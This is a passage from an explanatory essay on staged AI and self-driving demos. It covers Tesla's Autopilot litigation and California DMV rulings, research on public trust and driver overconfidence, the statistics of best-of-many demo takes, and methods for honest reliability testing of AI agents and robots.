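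The dispute then moved to a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The cap would cut the total from $243 million to about $172 million.

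The two Florida cases are hard to reconcile on punitive damages, because both concern Autopilot and the same state standard. One difference is that Banner was a driver who had seen Tesla's warnings, which counted heavily against his estate, while Benavides was a bystander whom no dashboard message could have protected.

Tesla has settled other cases before trial. One concerned Genesis Mendoza Martinez, who died in California in February 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a parked fire truck. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reported the confidential settlement in September 2026. The judge, Vince Chhabria, had rejected a claim that Tesla concealed facts but let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed, finding the name "Autopilot" misleading. His ruling also made it possible for the family to use Musk's years of promises about self-driving as evidence. The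 settlement prevented a trial that might have tested how far such promises influence what drivers do.

### Regulators and buyers

On December 16, 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for driver assistance (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). This is the clearest official finding against Tesla's marketing, but it concerned written material from May 2021 onwards, mainly on Tesla's website, and not the video. The DMV also objected to Tesla's statement that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which closely resembles the 2016 caption.

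An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. On February 17, 2026, the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that the company had stopped using the name in its California marketing and would keep both licences. Tesla had already renamed its more advanced product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

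Buyers who say that Tesla deceived them about self-driving have had less success. In October 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that they could not sue as a class. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, this was because they had no proof that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware. The statement at issue was not the video, but a class action over the video could run into the same difficulty, because each buyer might have to show that he or she had watched it.

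### Have the early statements come true?

*Appellate Victory on Tesla’s Autopilot Technology* (2025), by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that won the Banner appeal for Tesla, describes the company's early claims as "aspirational statements—which have since proven true". It calls the current system "nearly fully autonomous" and credits it with a tenfold increase in road safety, but gives no data.

The California DMV disagrees. In its February 2026 announcement, the department repeated that cars with the features it had examined could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla advertised them, "and cannot now". The features have improved a great deal since 2016, when customers' cars could not handle traffic lights and Tesla still had much to build before they could do what the video showed. But according to the department's finding, a Tesla owner still cannot sit in the driver's seat only for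 legal reasons, as the man in the video appeared to do.

Even the law firm, which writes "nearly", doesn't go as far as "no human input at all". The firm's history of Autopilot undermines the video more than critics' complaints do, because it describes the product as having started the decade as "an advanced cruise control device".

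## What do such demos do to public trust and to judgments of AI ability?

Critics of faked demos often predict that exposure will destroy public trust. Elsayed predicts the same for AI washing in general, arguing from the history of greenwashing that exaggeration may win a company short-term legitimacy but erodes trust once people find out. Elsayed ran no experiment, and a separate experiment on false claims about AI only partly supports the prediction.

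Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, asked 401 people in the United States to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. Participants then read that they had fallen ill months later and that the insurer had covered less than they expected. They were also told whether the insurer had used AI to calculate their coverage. Each person read one of the four versions and rated the company on seven-point scales.

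| Company's claim | What it did | Attitude to company | Likelihood of renewing | Sense of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | Used AI | 2.49 | 2.04 | 5.06 |
| Uses AI | Did not use AI | 2.44 | 2.22 | 5.20 |
| Does not use AI | Used AI | 2.12 | 1.95 | 5.51 |
| Does not use AI | Did not use AI | 3.39 | 3.06 | 4.37 |

Companies that falsely denied using AI scored much worse on attitude than companies that honestly did without it, a gap of almost one standard deviation (effect size 0.97). The effect on renewal was 0.78. Falsely claiming to use AI did not significantly change attitudes (−0.04) or renewal (0.13) compared with honestly using it.

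Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla suggest that people now expect companies to exaggerate their use of AI and so mind it less. They did not measure those expectations, and their results could also mean that exaggeration hurts a company more than they suggest. A company without AI scored 3.39 on average when it admitted this and 2.44 when it claimed to use AI. The researchers did not test that difference, but it is three-quarters as large as the one for falsely denying AI use. Some of it may reflect a dislike of AI in insurance, since companies that used AI and said so scored about as low as those that falsely claimed to use it.

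The experiment was also about whether a company used AI, not how well its AI worked. Participants read a few sentences and saw no video, so their answers are weak evidence of how people feel when they learn that a robot they watched had a remote operator.

### Overconfident drivers

Trust can also be too high, which is dangerous in a car. For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) recruited 90 drivers who had never driven a car that could steer and control its speed at the same time. All drove the same Cadillac, with its branding removed or covered. Beforehand, half received material that called its driver assistance "AutonoDrive" and stressed what the system could do. The other half received material that called it "DriveAssist" and stressed its limitations and the driver's responsibility. In each half, a third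 read a booklet, a third watched a video and a third had a demonstration on the road. Neither version contained anything false or left out important safety information.

All but two of the 90 participants understood that they had to keep paying attention to the road, but the AutonoDrive group overestimated what the system could do. AAA (2020), the motoring organisation whose foundation sponsored the study, reported that 42% of that group expected the car to avoid a vehicle steering into it from the side, compared with 4% of the DriveAssist group, although the training material had told both groups that the system could not do this. It also reported that 45% of the AutonoDrive group said the system would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone at the wheel, compared with 13% of the DriveAssist group.

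These beliefs affected how people drove. On a 31-mile highway trip, the AutonoDrive group spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. At one point the system returned control to the driver without warning. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet on the study (2020), the AutonoDrive group was more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond. At the road's 60-mph limit, a car travels about 440 feet in five seconds.

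People who had a live demonstration found their training more useful than the other groups did. They also kept their hands and feet away from the controls the most, and were the least likely to respond promptly when the system handed back control. Only 70% of them knew that the system would steer only on limited-access highways, compared with 97% of the people who had the booklet or the video. Each kind of training was given to just 30 people, and most questionnaire answers did not differ between the groups. Still, even honest demonstrations by researchers with nothing to sell made people more confident without consistently making them better informed.

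Singer and Jenness also describe a 2013 experiment by Beggiato and Krems that fits Elsayed's prediction better. Fifty-one people read about adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, and then used it in a driving simulator three times over six weeks. The group whose description left out the system's problems started with high trust, but its trust fell over the drives and ended lower than any other group's. Trust generally rose among people who had read an accurate description or one with made-up problems added.

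However, experience corrects only the mistakes it exposes. In a follow-up with 15 drivers, Beggiato and colleagues found that people tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered. Someone who watches a demo but never uses the product may therefore keep overestimating it indefinitely.

### From one success to other tasks

Viewers also use a demo to guess what else a system can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses. Each participant estimated how likely an AI model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate, so they did not assume that a model able to do one thing could do everything.

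When people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. Seeing a model answer an economics problem correctly made them more confident that it would solve a simple arithmetic problem, but Meta's Llama 2 got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. The researchers also trained a program to predict how people would revise their estimates, and used it to compare eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if users were willing to rely on answers they thought more likely right than wrong, and worst if users required 99% confidence, although the eight scores were then very close. In the 99% case, a capable model's successes can lead people to trust it on questions it will get wrong.

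The program predicted that people would revise their beliefs 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If demo viewers behave similarly, a company that cuts the failures out of a video removes the evidence most likely to change their beliefs.

Some successes also impress people more than others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. It answered 82% correctly, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found the problem. But 911 participants who were asked to predict its performance expected it to struggle where people struggle. A success on a problem that people find hard raised their estimates more than a success on an easy one. A company can take advantage of this by choosing a task that looks difficult to people, whether or not it is difficult for the machine.

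In a second experiment, participants assigned each of 60 problems to either a human or an AI, then learned whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The groups had only 59 and 58 people, but the result is a reason to be wary of demos that give a system a friendly voice or a human shape.

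*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they did not.

### What the best of many takes can prove

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) warns researchers against "excessive reliance on single examples" when they assess an AI model. A demo is usually a single example that the company has picked.

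Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each try, and a company privately films *n* independent takes and releases the best one. The chance that every take fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of getting at least one good take is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table below compares a weak system that succeeds 20% of the time with a strong one that succeeds 95% of the time. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a good video is if the system is strong than if it is weak. A ratio of 1 means the video doesn't help tell them apart.

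| Private takes | Weak system gets a good take | Strong system gets a good take | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% | 4.75 |
| 5 | 67.2% | over 99.9% | 1.49 |
| 10 | 89.3% | over 99.9% | 1.12 |
| 20 | 98.8% | over 99.9% | 1.01 |

After 20 takes, both companies almost certainly have a flawless video. A viewer who began with a 50% chance that the system is strong should now raise it to 50.3%. If the company had announced a single attempt in advance and succeeded, the viewer should raise it to 83%. Five attempts announced in advance, all successful, would give a likelihood ratio of about 2,400 and raise the chance above 99.9%.

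Viewers would also learn a great deal if companies disclosed how many takes they needed. A first success on the third take favours the weak system by a likelihood ratio of about 54 to 1. A first-take success would instead favour the strong system, even though the footage would be identical.

The figure of 2,400 depends on the attempts being independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, points out that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. If good lighting guarantees success, five runs under the same lamp provide little more evidence than one. The figure also compares only two possible systems. Five straight successes practically rule out a 20% success rate, but a system that works 55% of the time would still produce them in about one of every 20 sets of five attempts.

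Ruling out moderately unreliable systems takes many more trials. According to *Physical AI*, a system that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a failure rate as high as 13.9%, and one that succeeds in 50 out of 50 could have a failure rate as high as 5.8%. Telling a robot that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 trials of each.

Hidden help is a separate flaw that repeating a demo won't reveal. If a person is steering a robot, *p* is the success rate of the two together, so a hundred perfect runs show only that the pair is reliable. Likewise, if Tesla had repeated its 2016 drive a hundred times, viewers would have learned only how often the car could complete a route that Tesla had mapped for it.

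### Better evidence

Researchers who test AI agents use "pass@k" for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which is what a best-of-many video measures. They call the chance that all *k* attempts succeed "pass^k", and a customer who relies on a product every day needs to know this number. Over five attempts, the strong system in the table has a pass@k of almost 100% and a pass^k of 77%. For the weak system, the figures are 67% and 0.03%.

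In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks, which included web research and simulated customer service. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was low across all the models, and agents often failed tasks they had solved in other runs. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster.

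The researchers also reworded each task in five ways and found that some models did noticeably worse when only the phrasing had changed. A company that rehearses one wording for a demo would hide that weakness. The study used only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and the newest models it tested date from mid-2026. But a company could easily copy its method by running the same task several times, varying the wording, and publishing every result.

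Robot demos need further precautions because a robot's surroundings strongly affect its performance. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed its next eight attempts from the same starting positions. A company that films in one carefully arranged room could easily miss or conceal this problem.

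Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend defining success before the test and having someone else score it. Three of them once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over on the table. Two of them called the attempt a failure, and the third called it a success.

The TRI LBM Team (2025), a group at the Toyota Research Institute, ran such a test on a large scale for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The team ran 1,800 real-world trials, with 50 for each combination of task, control program and test condition. They ran the programs in random order and did not tell the evaluators which one was controlling the robot. They also published their failures. In a simulated task that involved turning a cup upside down, one program succeeded in 67 of 200 runs, and in 89 the robot never left its starting position, which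 a video of a successful run would not have shown.

Most robotics research falls short of that standard. *FailBench* (2026) reports that researchers typically compare robot control programs on 20 to 30 real-world trials, too few to tell with confidence which is better. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes the Toyota group's warning that many papers may be "measuring statistical noise". Still, a paper that reports 14 successes in 20 trials is much more informative than a video of one success.

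Outsiders can also make it harder for teams to submit only their best take. *ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets laboratories anywhere submit robot tests for central judging. The software registers each trial as soon as it starts and limits how many a team gets, so a team can't film 20 attempts and submit one. The team must show a one-time code to an independent camera, so it can't use old footage. The software sends the server digital fingerprints of randomly chosen frames during the trial, and a fingerprint of the complete video at the end. If anyone edits the recording afterwards, the fingerprints no longer match.

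These checks establish that a video is recent, complete and unedited, but they don't show whether a remote operator was controlling the robot. To rule out hidden help, outsiders need to use the system themselves and choose tasks that the company has not prepared for. Answer.AI did both during its month with Devin, which is why 20 tasks were enough to cast doubt on Cognition's launch video.

### Dismissing real progress

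People who learn that a company faked a demo can wrongly conclude that the technology doesn't work. The best of 20 private takes provides almost no evidence, so viewers who find out about the other 19 should return to their earlier beliefs unless they also learn how many takes failed. Staging does give some reason to doubt the particular system, because a company whose product works well has less need to stage a demo. But it is weak evidence about other companies' systems or later versions. For example, AI could discuss a live camera view within 15 months of the Gemini video.

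People can also reject a useful system after watching it make mistakes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people turned against a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

Dreyfuss and Raux found that the kind of mistake matters too. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some failed answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were bizarre, such as answering a question about car seats with advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the ordinary mistakes, 49% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the bizarre ones. Yet Dewey was a good source of advice, and parents rated a large majority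 of its answers as highly useful.
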